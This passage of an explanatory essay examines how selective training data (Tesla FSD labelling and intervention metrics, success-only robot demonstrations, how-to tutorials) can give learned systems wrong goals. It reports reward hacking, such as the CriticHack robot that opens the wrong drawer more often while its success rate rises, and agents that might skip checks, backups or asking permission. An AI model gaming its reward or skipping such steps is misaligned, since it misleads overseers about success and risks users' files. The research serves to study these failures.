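Musk also told the engineers to increase the distance cars drove on FSD before a person intervened. Isaacson describes 85-inch screens in the office that showed this distance in real time, and a gong that the engineers could bang when they fixed a cause of interventions. When they saw drivers repeatedly take over in a particular situation, such as a lane change, they adjusted the rules and the network.

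Measuring miles between interventions has an advantage over grading clips, because it reflects what the car does on the road, including in situations that no grader thought of. A frightening mistake lowers the score whether or not it breaks a law. But the score only falls when the supervising driver objects to something. Suppose drivers intervene at one in 50 full stops at empty junctions, pressing the accelerator out of impatience, but at only one in 500 slow rolls. On a route with one such junction per mile and no other interventions, a car that stops completely will average 50 miles between interventions, compared with 500 for a car that rolls through.

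Musk behaved like the impatient driver when he tested the new network in April 2023. During a 25-minute drive through Palo Alto he never touched the wheel, but he tapped the accelerator a couple of times when he thought the car was too cautious, such as when it deferred too much at a four-way stop. Isaacson calls this intervening, but he doesn't say whether Tesla counted such taps in its figures. If it did, engineers trying to improve those figures would have had a reason to make the car less deferential.

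### Rules that labelers left out

Some labelers told Business Insider that Tesla had instructed them to put human habits ahead of the law. Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former employees, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs*. Quartz, quoting the report, writes that seven workers said Tesla sometimes seemed relaxed about road rules. Some said they had been told to ignore signs banning U-turns or turns on red, so that the system would not learn to obey them. One described the approach as "a driver-first mentality" and thought the idea was to make the car drive as a human would.

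If these accounts are accurate, the violations would come from a deliberate choice of goal, so more representative footage would not prevent them. The accounts don't show how many clips the instruction covered or whether it still applies. The instruction might also have had a narrower purpose than the workers knew, since labelers see only part of the system.

According to a more recent Reuters investigation published by Carrier Management (2026), labelers in Utah were marking examples of both good and bad driving and passing problems to engineers. Five former labelers said FSD clips regularly showed speeding, which engineers and managers treated as a low priority. One said cars often exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 miles an hour after Tesla introduced "Mad Max", a mode for more aggressive driving. Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions. The mode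 is evidence that Tesla lets customers choose between driving styles, so an aggressive manoeuvre is not necessarily a habit the network picked up by accident.

Online posts also influence the training, although the footage comes from Tesla's own fleet. Four former employees told Reuters that managers often started projects in response to news stories or social media posts about FSD's mistakes. One project followed a video in which sunlight reflected off a passenger's watch, blinded a camera and shut FSD down. Fixing filmed faults makes sense, but it favours those that people find worth filming. An owner is more likely to post a car ignoring a railway crossing than one creeping through a stop sign as the owner would.

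### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD, covering an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 injuries and no deaths. The most common reports involved cars running red lights or entering oncoming lanes. In six reported crashes, a car ran a red light and collided with other vehicles.

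FSD learned from human drivers, but the violations alone don't show whether its training data caused them, or which data did. Some of the cars that ran red lights had first come to a complete stop. People seldom wait at a red light and then drive straight into cross traffic, so this doesn't look like a common habit that the network copied. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about the location caused the system to fail. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there.

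A car that ran a red light may have mistaken it for green, which is a belief error. If it recognised the red light and went anyway, it may have learned a bad rule from good drivers. For example, people waiting at a light usually set off at about the same time as the cars beside them, so a clone could learn to follow its neighbours instead of the signal. It would then set off on red when the next lane got a green arrow. Careful drivers could teach this rule as easily as careless ones, because the two cues coincide in most clips, much as the coin and the right-hand wall did in CoinRun.

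The complaints are also a selected sample. People report a car that frightens them, but an owner who likes rolling stops has no reason to tell NHTSA about one. The 58 incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often FSD commits violations that most drivers accept, which are the ones that copying typical drivers would be most likely to produce.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for evidence that could separate some of these explanations. By December 2025, the agency had 62 complaints, up from 44, along with 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks for a timeline of each crash, including how the system classified the signal, whether the classification was accurate, whether it conflicted with map data, and what the car planned to do. If the system correctly classified a light as red but still planned to go, misreading the light would be a less likely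 explanation. NHTSA also asked about causes in general terms, but none of the letter's eleven numbered requests mentions training data or how Tesla chose its clips.

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, and NHTSA later gave the company five more weeks, according to LexisNexis' *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. In May 2026, Reuters listed the investigation as one of four active ones into Tesla's driving software. NHTSA does not appear to have closed it or published a cause since then.

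A newer complaint is about speeding, which people do all the time. In September 2026, a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner's evidence included three social media videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected and lists four incidents, none of them a crash. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

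Speeding past a school looks more like a habit copied from ordinary drivers than driving into cross traffic does. But a taxi would also speed if its software failed to detect the sign or failed to recognize that the lower limit was in force at that hour. To test whether the habit was copied, Tesla could retrain the same network without clips of drivers speeding in school zones, then compare the two versions on the same streets with the lower limit clearly displayed.

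## Robot demonstrations that almost always succeed

Robotics laboratories also choose which behaviour their robots should copy, and they mostly keep recordings of successes. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) introduced a widely used collection of more than a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot. In most of them, a person successfully steers the robot through a task. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) gave the top score to every recording they took from this collection because they counted demonstrations as successes.

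Laboratories made these recordings mainly to train behavioural clones, which copy mistakes as readily as good technique. Failures are also hard to collect, because a robot works in real time, can break things, and often needs someone to put the objects back after each attempt. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, add that laboratories often filter out or withhold the failures they do record.

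This selection therefore happens in laboratories, not when people decide what to post online. People who film how-to videos also leave out mistakes, but a laboratory knows which recordings it discarded and could keep such recordings in future.

Selecting successful demonstrations is probably useful for cloning, as filtering a complete record for success was in the staircase example. But laboratories now use the same recordings to train reward models, which also have to score failures. Without examples of failure, a robot's reward, and therefore its goal, can be distorted, whereas in the driving models the missing crashes distorted predictions.

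### When elapsed time looks like progress

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, trained a reward model that takes a video of a robot and an instruction, such as "close the door", and estimates how much of the task is done. Nobody has to label the frames. In a successful video of T frames, the target score for frame t is

t / T

and training reduces the squared difference between this target and the model's estimate. If the video shows a different task from the one in the instruction, the target is zero throughout.

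Suppose a robot has to move a cup from a table to a shelf, and every demonstration takes 100 frames. The gripper closes on the cup at frame 30, and the cup reaches the shelf at frame 100. In a new attempt, the robot drops the cup back onto the table at frame 80, and the arm continues to the shelf empty.

| Frame | What the video shows | Score that follows time | Score that follows the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
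| 30 | The gripper closes on the cup | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 80 | The cup starts to fall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 81 | The cup is back on the table | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| 100 | The empty gripper reaches the shelf | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Total for all 100 frames | | 50.5 | 38.4 |

A successful attempt also totals 50.5, so an agent that maximised the time-based score would have no reason to hold on to the cup. This would be a goal error, because the agent might predict the fall correctly and have the skill to prevent it.

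Both scores fit the successful videos perfectly, just as "go right" and "get the coin" both fit CoinRun's training levels. The videos with the wrong instruction don't distinguish between the scores either, because they teach the model to check which task the robot is attempting, but not whether the attempt is working.

Zhang and colleagues anticipated this problem. To keep the model from simply counting frames, they gave it only the first frame's position in the sequence, whereas networks of this kind usually receive every frame's position. The model can still judge time from the arm's movement, though, because an arm near the shelf normally means the task is almost done.

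They also made artificial failures by playing part of a video backwards. In the cup example, they might stop at frame 80 and run back to frame 60, while the target falls from 0.80 to 0.60. They tested the model by having it rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at unfamiliar simulated tasks. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the correct order, compared with 0.56 for a version trained without rewinding.

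Restoring the position of every frame lowered this correlation to 0.71, probably because the model learned to predict rising rewards whatever the video showed. In unfamiliar videos of successes, the same change raised the correlation between scores and time from 0.79 to 0.85, so a developer who tested only on successes would have picked the worse model.

Rewinding is an imperfect substitute for real failures. A rewound cup travels back in the gripper, whereas a dropped cup falls while the arm moves on. Liang, Lin and colleagues make this point in their November 2026 survey, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. They also tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies. On most attempts in which the robot lost progress or didn't finish, nearly two thirds of the models followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. A common test for reward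 models measures how steadily scores rise during successful videos, so a model that tracked only elapsed time would get a perfect score.

Even so, a reward learned from successes and rewound videos can be useful. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to train a two-armed robot on five real tasks, and an hour of practice raised its average success rate from 12% to 68%. A person also told the robot when it had succeeded, which would have limited the harm from a misleading progress score.

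### How well reward models agree with people

Tian and colleagues tested whether the scores from three reward models agree with people's judgments of how well real robots perform. They trained one, ReWiND, on Open X-Embodiment. For the second, GVL, they asked GPT-5 to analyse a video's frames and then score them. The third, Dopamine, is a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) that its developers had trained further to predict progress.

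The human judgments came from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at different sites choose tasks for robots. Several control policies attempt each task from similar starting positions, and the evaluator doesn't know which policy is which. The evaluator scores each attempt from 0 to 100 and explains in writing why one was better than another. Tian and colleagues took pairs of attempts with different human scores and added up each reward model's scores over each video. They then counted how often the attempt with the higher total was also the one the evaluator had scored higher, which would happen half the time by chance.

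| Kind of task | Share of pairs ranked as people ranked them |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 0.72–0.77 |
| Turning objects around, pouring | Low to mid 0.6s |
| Using tools | 0.52–0.62 |

The researchers also filmed a robot in their laboratory. They instructed it to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid struck the bowl, but all three models gave the attempt high scores. In a RoboArena video, a robot spilled nuts outside the plate while pouring, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

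Tian and colleagues conclude that the models are too optimistic because their training data lacks failures. The evidence of optimism comes mainly from the example videos, since a model that scored good attempts too low would also disagree with people. The lack of failures in robot demonstrations doesn't easily explain GVL's results, because GVL uses GPT-5, which did not learn mainly from such demonstrations but had similar trouble with the harder tasks. Tian and colleagues reply that subtle robot failures are rare in the training data of general-purpose models too.

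The researchers tested their remedy by putting examples of failures in GVL's prompt, without retraining the model. Written descriptions of the failures, which a language model had condensed from the evaluators' comments, made little difference. Adding videos of them improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as placing and pushing, where a typical failure is grabbing the wrong object.

The videos were not enough for the hardest tasks, where the robot may seem to make progress while handling something unsafely. For these, the researchers also gave GVL a score for each moment of a failed attempt, to show where the reward should fall. To get these scores, they had GVL rate the same pair of attempts ten times and kept ratings that matched the human preference. The extra scores improved accuracy by about 10% on pouring and tool use.

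This suggests that the failures contained information the model lacked. However, the examples came from the same tasks GVL then judged, and none of the three versions gave it extra videos of successes instead, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing more of each task.

### Turning successes into failures

Lee and colleagues made training examples of failure without recording any failures. They took videos of successes and changed the instructions. For example, a robot that puts a pepper in a pot has failed if its instruction was to clean the pot, and has made some progress if its instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut videos short, before the robot finished. Each example got a score from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion, and an AI model rejected examples whose scores didn't fit the video.

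They trained two reward models on 45,072 examples, including 7,337 RoboArena attempts with naturally occurring failures. They then tested 22 models on 2,831 episodes whose scores a person had checked. The larger of their own models had the lowest average error, at 0.67 points, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics.

To find out what the made-up failures contributed, they retrained the smaller model without some of them:

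| Training data | Average error on the whole benchmark | Average error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without the shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any made-up failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on made-up failures reduced the overall error by about 40%. But outside RoboArena, the benchmark's failures were also made by relabelling and shortening, so the model trained without made-up failures was tested on a kind of failure it had not trained on. On RoboArena, where the failures were real, the made-up ones made almost no difference, possibly because all three versions of the model had already trained on real failures from other RoboArena attempts.

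A better reward model should also train a better robot. Lee and colleagues checked this on three simulated tasks by training policies with reward models of varying accuracy. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's eventual performance was 0.83. They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks and ran 20 trials of each:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
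|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward was clearly the more useful of the two learned rewards, but it was still worse than a person. The two models differ in much more than their failure data, so this comparison doesn't show how much the made-up failures helped the robot.

### Which failures are worth recording

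Real failures take time to collect, so it helps to know which kinds are worth the effort. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compared four sources of failures. In the most laborious, an operator guided the robot's arm through a deliberate mistake, then had the robot replay it. The others were attempts by an existing policy, videos of a person making mistakes by hand, and scripted mistakes in a simulated copy of the scene.

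They trained Robometer, an existing reward model, a little further on each source. They then trained a robot with each version on three real tasks: taking the lid off a pot, pouring, and stacking cups. The robot's average success rate was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with the adapted versions. Guiding the arm gave the best average, but it produced only eight more successes in 60 trials than the weakest source, which could be chance, so the sources that are easier to collect seem worth using.

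In the cup-stacking task, practice with the original Robometer lowered the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%. Some of the cups were already stacked at the start, and Robometer gave about half credit before the robot had moved any. The adapted versions avoided some such mistakes. But they had also trained on successful demonstrations of the same tasks, so part of their advantage may come from familiarity with the tasks rather than from training on failures.

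Adding more failures sometimes made results worse. Ten policy attempts per task improved Robometer's judgments, but twenty made them worse than they were with no extra training. Simulated failures also became harmful at 25 to 30 per task. Larger datasets meant longer training, so it is unclear whether the amount of data or the length of training caused the decline.

They also found a weaker link between a reward model's test score and the robot's success than Lee and colleagues did. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, the correlation was at most 0.40, which could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues' simulated study probably covered a wider range of quality, because it compared reward models at different stages of training, including one with no training for the task. A test on recorded videos may identify a broken reward model without showing which of several decent ones will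 train the best robot.

Adding failures to GVL's prompt also didn't help much, whatever their source. Tian and colleagues had more success prompting GPT-5 with failures than Thiruvenkadam and colleagues had with the older GPT-4o, so how well this works may depend on the underlying model or on how the examples are scored.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFailAtlas*, provide evidence that labels matter as well as quantity. They collected 124,354 attempts by a robot policy in simulation, of which 85,969 failed. For 29,500 of the attempts, they labelled what went wrong, which parts of the task remained undone, and whether the robot recovered. They then trained policies on five simulated tasks with different rewards:

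| Reward during practice | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 38.0% |
| The simulator's own success signal | 40.8% |
| Learned reward for progress and success | 40.0% |
| Learned reward with penalties for specific failures | 50.6% |

Both learned rewards came from the same successes and failures, so including failures in the data was not enough to beat the simulator's signal. Only the reward that also subtracted points for particular mistakes, such as losing grip of an object, beat it. That reward was slightly less accurate at estimating progress than the one without penalties, but it trained better policies.

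Failures can also help a behavioural clone if someone demonstrates what to do next. When a robot dropped or missed an object in two real tasks, Zhao and colleagues had operators take over and finish the job. Training on these corrections produced seven more successes in 100 trials than training on ordinary demonstrations. That difference could be due to chance, but the approach avoids teaching the clone to repeat the mistake.

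### A higher success rate with the wrong goal

The clearest goal error in this research comes from a robot whose success rate went up. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They then ran 120 trials of each kind of policy on a real robot:

| Reward during practice | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper one |
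|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's record of task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

All the policies had the same starting point and training method, so the reward explains why the robot opened the wrong drawer so often. A developer who checked only the success rate would have thought that training with Robometer had worked.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula. Their training penalises a policy for departing from its starting behaviour, as OpenAI's did in Minecraft. With this penalty, the best policy satisfies

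new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Any outcome that scores better than average becomes more common, even if another outcome scores higher still. In the simulator, the original policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the upper one in 14.1%. Suppose these outcomes score 0.8 and 0.75, all other failures score 0.2, and β is 1. The formula raises successes to 25.2% and wrong-drawer failures to 19.6%, because both replace attempts in which the robot achieved little.

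In a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube beside a decoy. Before training, the researchers used this reasoning to predict which of three layouts would make the robot choose the decoy more often. In that layout, the share of attempts in which the robot stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%, with no such rise in the other two.

Luo and colleagues don't trace these errors to a shortage of failures in the training data, and Liang and colleagues report that Robometer's data included failed attempts. RoboReward 8B had the same problem with the drawers, even though Lee and colleagues had changed instructions partly to make the model attend to the instructions. A collection can contain many failures and still not teach a reward model to penalise the failure that is easiest for a policy to reach.

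Luo and colleagues fixed this error without collecting more data. They re-rendered each simulated attempt with every object not named in the instruction returned to its original place, then scored the new video, so opening the upper drawer no longer earned any credit. On the real robot, the resulting policies opened the middle drawer in 18.3% of trials and failed by opening the upper one in 10.8%.

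### Objections to collecting more failures

General-purpose AI models may not need examples of robots failing, because they have already learned from many accidents on the web, including videos of people falling over. Tian and colleagues reply that such footage rarely shows robots and doesn't include people's ratings of how bad each mistake was. The November tests by Liang and colleagues give both sides some support. General-purpose models were good at spotting when a robot had dropped something but poor at noticing when it had put an object in the wrong place, a mistake that looks like progress unless the model checks the instruction.

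GPT-6.1 Sol was the best of the 27 models at ranking finished attempts, but when it scored whole videos, it detected only 24% of the moments when a robot lost progress. Web training may therefore be enough for choosing the best of several recordings. A robot that learns by practising needs a more reliable reward, because practice reinforces any behaviour that the reward wrongly scores highly.

Another objection is that the sensors are at fault, because cameras don't measure force or touch and a reward model can't penalise what it can't detect. Tian and colleagues answer that people can judge the same attempts without those signals. However, Liang and colleagues found that extra cameras improved the results of all four versions of Robo-Dopamine they tested and of another model, SOLE-R1. None of the models they tested could flag a view as too poor to judge. More sensors and more examples of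 failure address different mistakes, and the collision between the lid and the bowl was visible on camera.

Deliberately collecting dangerous failures doesn't scale well, so some researchers would prefer a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. A robot could then ignore highly uncertain scores. Tian and colleagues point out that a developer who has only successful demonstrations can't measure how often the model gives a failure a high score. Uncertainty estimates may also miss subtle failures, because a lid that clips a bowl looks much like one that doesn't. They would probably work better for behaviour that looks nothing like the demonstrations, but some of that behaviour may be good, such as an emergency swerve in a car.

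When a computer can measure success directly, hand-written rewards avoid the problem. Training the drawer policies on the simulator's completion signal did not make them open the wrong drawer more often. But policies can learn poorly from a correct signal, as in the five tasks of Zhao and colleagues, where penalties for specific failures added almost ten percentage points. It is also hard to write a rule for an instruction such as "carefully". Tian and colleagues expect the two approaches to complement each other. For example, a written rule could forbid contact with the bowl while a learned reward scored how well the robot handled the lid.

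## Tutorials: demonstrations made to teach

Robotics laboratories keep successful recordings because they want robots to copy good examples. People who make tutorials also want viewers to copy them, but they change how they act as well. Someone showing a child how to tie a shoelace moves slowly, exaggerates, and pauses at or repeats the important steps (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020, *Communication in Action*). People who record software lessons tend to cut loading screens and failed attempts, and to start with a sample file already open. Instructions for human readers can also skip intermediate actions or assume that the program is already in the right state, according to *TutorialGUI* (Fu, Yao and colleagues, 2026).

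In the staircase example, players played normally and then chose which runs to post. A teacher considers the viewer while choosing what to do, so even a complete collection of lessons would misrepresent how people normally work.

### Showing and doing

The difference can be useful. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compare cooking a chicken for dinner with teaching a beginner to cook one. The teacher might make sure the beginner sees them wash their hands after touching the raw meat, so the lesson draws attention to a precaution that is easy to miss at an ordinary dinner. They model a teacher who knows the true reward R and chooses a path with probability

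P(path | R) ∝ P_observer(R | path)^α

Here P_observer is how strongly the path would suggest R to someone who thought the teacher was just doing the task. A larger α means the teacher cares more about being informative.

They tested the model with online workers on small grids. In the first experiment, some people only had to reach a goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. People could reach one of the goals by going right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first could also lead to the lower-right corner, so an observer learns more from seeing someone go up first. For each of the two goals where the route mattered, people who were teaching took the more informative route in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who only had to reach the goal.

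In the second experiment, the goal was worth 10 points and white tiles were worth nothing. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points). People who were playing took efficient routes to the goal. People who were teaching walked through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and stepped back and forth between safe colours. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the players. Steps carried no penalty, and both groups scored about the same.

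In the 2020 paper, Ho and colleagues showed 464 of these paths to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high when the path came from someone who was teaching, and about 1.14 times as high when the researchers told participants that the demonstrator was trying to communicate.

A standard IRL algorithm also recovered the rewards more accurately from teaching than from ordinary play. But the researchers let it assign a positive reward only to the goal. Without that limit, it might have wrongly assigned positive rewards to orange and cyan when someone stepped back and forth between them.

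### Mistaking emphasis for preference

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use a simpler example, in which a robot watches a person walk to a goal and has to work out whether walking on grass is acceptable. It already knows that pavement is fine. Suppose the two routes are equally short, and add a third possibility, that the person enjoys walking on grass. The chance that the person takes the grass route might then be:

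| The truth about the grass | Person just walking | Person teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 0% | 0% |
| Allowed | 50% | 100% |
| Enjoyable | 100% | 100% |

A teacher who is allowed to walk on grass but has no preference for it will do so in every lesson, because walking on the pavement would leave the robot unsure whether grass is forbidden. If the robot initially considers the three explanations equally likely and takes three walks across the grass for ordinary walks, it will be 89% sure that the person enjoys grass, and more lessons will make it surer. It might then make detours across lawns. This goal error comes from mistaking the teacher's emphasis for a preference, much as a learner in the staircase example would mistake upload rates for one. A robot that knows it is watching a teacher rules out "forbidden" and considers the other two explanations equally likely.

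The robot that models the teacher also learns faster when grass is forbidden. After one walk on the pavement, it is certain that grass is forbidden, since a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. The literal robot, which assumes people are just walking, is 67% sure after one walk and needs five walks to pass 95%.

That speed is risky if the robot wrongly assumes the person is teaching. Someone who isn't teaching will take the pavement half the time even when grass is allowed, and the teaching-aware robot will conclude from a single such walk that grass is forbidden.

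### Which assumption is safer

Milli and Dragan prove that, when the robot can't tell whether a person is teaching, the literal assumption is safer. If U(person, robot) is how well the pair does, then

U(teaching, aware) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(ordinary, literal) ≥ U(ordinary, aware)

The first and last steps hold because a robot that responds optimally to the right model of the person does at least as well as any other robot. The middle step holds because a teacher who is trying to help a literal robot does at least as well with it as someone who is just doing the task. A literal robot with a teacher therefore never does worse than a teaching-aware robot with someone who is just doing the task.

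They then tested both robots on the paths from the coloured-tile experiment. As the proof predicts, the teaching-aware robot did worst with people who were just playing. Surprisingly, it did no better than the literal robot even with people who were trying to teach. One reason is that people teach inconsistently, and the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the teachers. In simulations, this inconsistency lowered the teaching-aware robot's accuracy by about ten percentage points, too little to explain the whole result.

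This is a good argument against building an elaborate theory of teaching into a robot, but it is less reassuring about online tutorials. In the coloured-tile game, no colour could be worth more than zero, so the literal robot could not mistake emphasis for enjoyment. The middle step of the proof also assumes that the teacher adapts to a literal robot. People who make YouTube tutorials adapt to human viewers, who know that nobody enjoys clicking through a settings menu. If a program copies every movement, a tutorial that is clearer to those viewers could mislead it more than ordinary behaviour would.

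### What instructional videos contain

Real lessons also contain a lot besides the task. Han, Xie and Zisserman (2022), in *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video*, examined 80 videos (about ten hours) from HowTo100M, a large collection of narrated how-to videos. Only 30% of the spoken sentences matched anything on screen, and only 15% were well aligned with it in time. Presenters often describe an action before or after doing it. They also greet viewers, describe how the food tastes and explain what an action will lead to.

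Discarding the sentences that match nothing on screen is a sensible remedy, as it was for MineCLIP, but it probably removes some of the best evidence about goals. In a cooking tutorial, for example, a sentence about how the dish should taste gives the reason for cooking it, which a camera can't show.

Presenters also do things unrelated to the lesson. *Extraneousness-Aware Imitation Learning* gives the example of wiping away sweat while cutting potatoes. Its method, EIL, learns a representation of camera images that accounts for the actions, then keeps only the moments it matches across several demonstrations. In simulation and on real robots, the resulting policies were comparable to those trained on perfect demonstrations.

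If only a few presenters take a precaution, the method might treat it as extraneous. For example, if one cook in ten checks that the knife is dry, the check might look as irrelevant to the task as wiping away sweat. This is conjecture, since the summary of the experiments does not mention precautions.

### Consulting a tutorial during a task

Computer-use agents, which operate programs by clicking and typing, can use tutorials without further training. In *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a method that finds YouTube tutorials for each task. A language model writes search queries and picks up to ten promising videos, each under ten minutes long. A vision-language model then uses each video's transcript and ten of its frames to check whether it shows the right program in use.

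The next stage turns each video into sequences of actions. The vision-language model infers what the presenter clicked or typed from changes on the screen. A filter then removes actions that seem unimportant or irrelevant to the video's main task, such as aimless cursor movements. The method splits the remaining actions into short sequences and writes an objective for each. Before each step of its own task, the agent can pick one sequence to consult, or none, and it keeps the same one as long as it stays useful.

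The researchers tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, using an agent built on GPT-5 mini. They found relevant videos for 211 of the 361 tasks.

| What the agent could consult | Success on the 211 tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.8% |
| Written tutorials | 44.0% |
| Video transcripts | 46.7% |
| Action sequences from videos | 50.3% |
| The same, without removing irrelevant actions | 46.6% |
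| The same, without screenshots | 45.6% |

The gain from videos is about seven tasks, so it could partly be luck. In a second test, on a set of artificial websites called WebArena, success rose similarly, from 47.3% to 51.5%. The videos for that test came from a collection made to cover the skills WebArena requires.

Fu and colleagues tried official tutorials for six scientific programs, such as the astronomy program Celestia. They extracted step-by-step procedures, along with notes on what the tools and settings do. An agent then carried out each procedure in the real program, filled in missing steps, and kept the procedure only if a model confirmed that it had worked. In a further stage, the agent used the working procedures as starting points to discover others. They gave GPT-5.5 different parts of this material for 169 tasks:

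| What GPT-5.5 could consult | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.9% |
| Notes only | 32.4% |
| Notes and untested procedures | 25.9% |
| Notes and tested procedures | 29.9% |
| Notes, tested procedures and discovered ones | 48.2% |

The agent did worse with untested procedures than with the notes alone, and in three of the six programs it did worse than with no help at all. Testing the procedures recovered some of the loss, although the tested versions also came with new screenshots. The discovered procedures produced the largest gain, which suggests that what the tutorials never covered mattered more than the steps they skipped.

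### Training on tutorials and screen recordings

Other developers train the agent itself on videos. For *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), researchers searched for phrases such as "Excel tutorial", then took every video from channels where at least 80% of a sample met their standards. They kept stretches where a cursor was nearly always visible, which left 7,377 of about 10,000 hours. An inverse dynamics model then inferred the actions in 39,000 videos, producing 1.52 million steps.

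The videos don't always show why presenters did each thing, so GPT-5 wrote a short explanation for every action, using the screens before and after it and up to two minutes of surrounding speech. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) describes a similar approach for phones, in which a model uses later parts of a tutorial to help infer the purpose of earlier actions. A model can usually infer this way why a presenter opened a menu, but it is less likely to infer why they made a backup, because nobody needs the backup in a lesson where nothing goes wrong.

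The VideoAgentTrek agent, trained first on the videos and then on human demonstrations, completed 14.1% of OSWorld tasks when allowed up to 20 steps and 15.8% when allowed up to 50. An agent trained only on the human demonstrations completed 9.3% at both limits. *Watch and Learn* (2025) describes a related system that also recovers actions from online videos and uses them either for training or as examples during a task.

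The inverse dynamics model adds a selection bias of its own. In a test on 23 hours of recordings, it detected 76% of mouse clicks but only 8% of key presses, which barely change the image on the screen, so a click is more than nine times as likely as a key press to enter the training data. If keyboard shortcuts count as key presses, as they probably do, someone who saves their work from the keyboard will usually seem not to have saved it. Lu and colleagues don't report how often their agent saves files, and the human demonstrations may have corrected any habit of not saving.

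Standard Intelligence's FDM-1 model learns from a much wider range of recordings. In *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, the company says it trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings labelled by contractors, then used it to label 11 million hours of recordings. FDM-1 learned to predict the next key press or mouse movement from part of that collection. The company mentions film editing and coding livestreams among the videos available online, and livestreams should include more of the mistakes and pauses that tutorials leave out.

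Standard Intelligence found that models trained on the automatically labelled videos were better at mouse control and using interfaces than models trained on the contractors' recordings, but slower to improve at typing. The company attributes the slower typing progress to errors in the labels. All of its published tests measure skill, such as hitting a target or modelling a 3D object, so they provide little evidence about what the model would try to do with someone's files.

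### Which omissions could change the goal

Most omissions from tutorials probably make an agent less skilled or give it wrong beliefs. There is the least evidence for the omissions that could change its goal.

| What the tutorial omits | Likely result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the program | Skill gap | Success rose by 4 points when Fu and colleagues completed and tested procedures |
| Waiting for things to load | Belief error about timing | Conjecture |
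| Mistakes and recovery | Skill gap | Conjecture for tutorials; correcting failures may have helped robots slightly |
| Checking the result | Skill gap or goal error | Added checks helped, but the tests did not separate the two |
| Making a backup | Possible goal error | Conjecture |
| Asking permission | Possible goal error | Conjecture |

Checking the result is the most interesting case because tutorials nearly always work. In the footage, finishing the last step and getting the right result happen together, as reaching the wall and reaching the coin did in CoinRun. An agent could learn to stop after the final click of an export, whether or not the file had been exported. Testers could make the export fail without an error message and see whether an agent that knows how to look for the file does so.

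The agent in *Video-as-Experience* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) attempts a task, then checks its work by watching a recording of the attempt and scoring it. If the score is too low, it extracts advice from a tutorial and tries again, up to three attempts in total. An earlier version of the agent completed 43.5% of OSWorld tasks in one attempt and 45.7% with the same checks and up to three attempts, but no tutorials. The full system completed 50.0%, helped by the tutorials and by further training in using them. Checking therefore seems useful, but the gain doesn't show what the agent was aiming for, because the researchers built the check into the procedure.

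Backups are harder to learn from tutorials. A presenter working on a sample spreadsheet has no reason to copy it first, since nobody cares if it is ruined. If no tutorial shows a backup, an agent that mistakes tutorials for ordinary work would infer that people don't think backups are worth the time. The agent's error might instead be a mistaken belief, if it has never seen a file damaged and doesn't expect it to happen. Telling the agent that the file is the only copy and that the next step often corrupts files would help show which error it has made. Some tutorials do cover backups, and a careful teacher may stress them.

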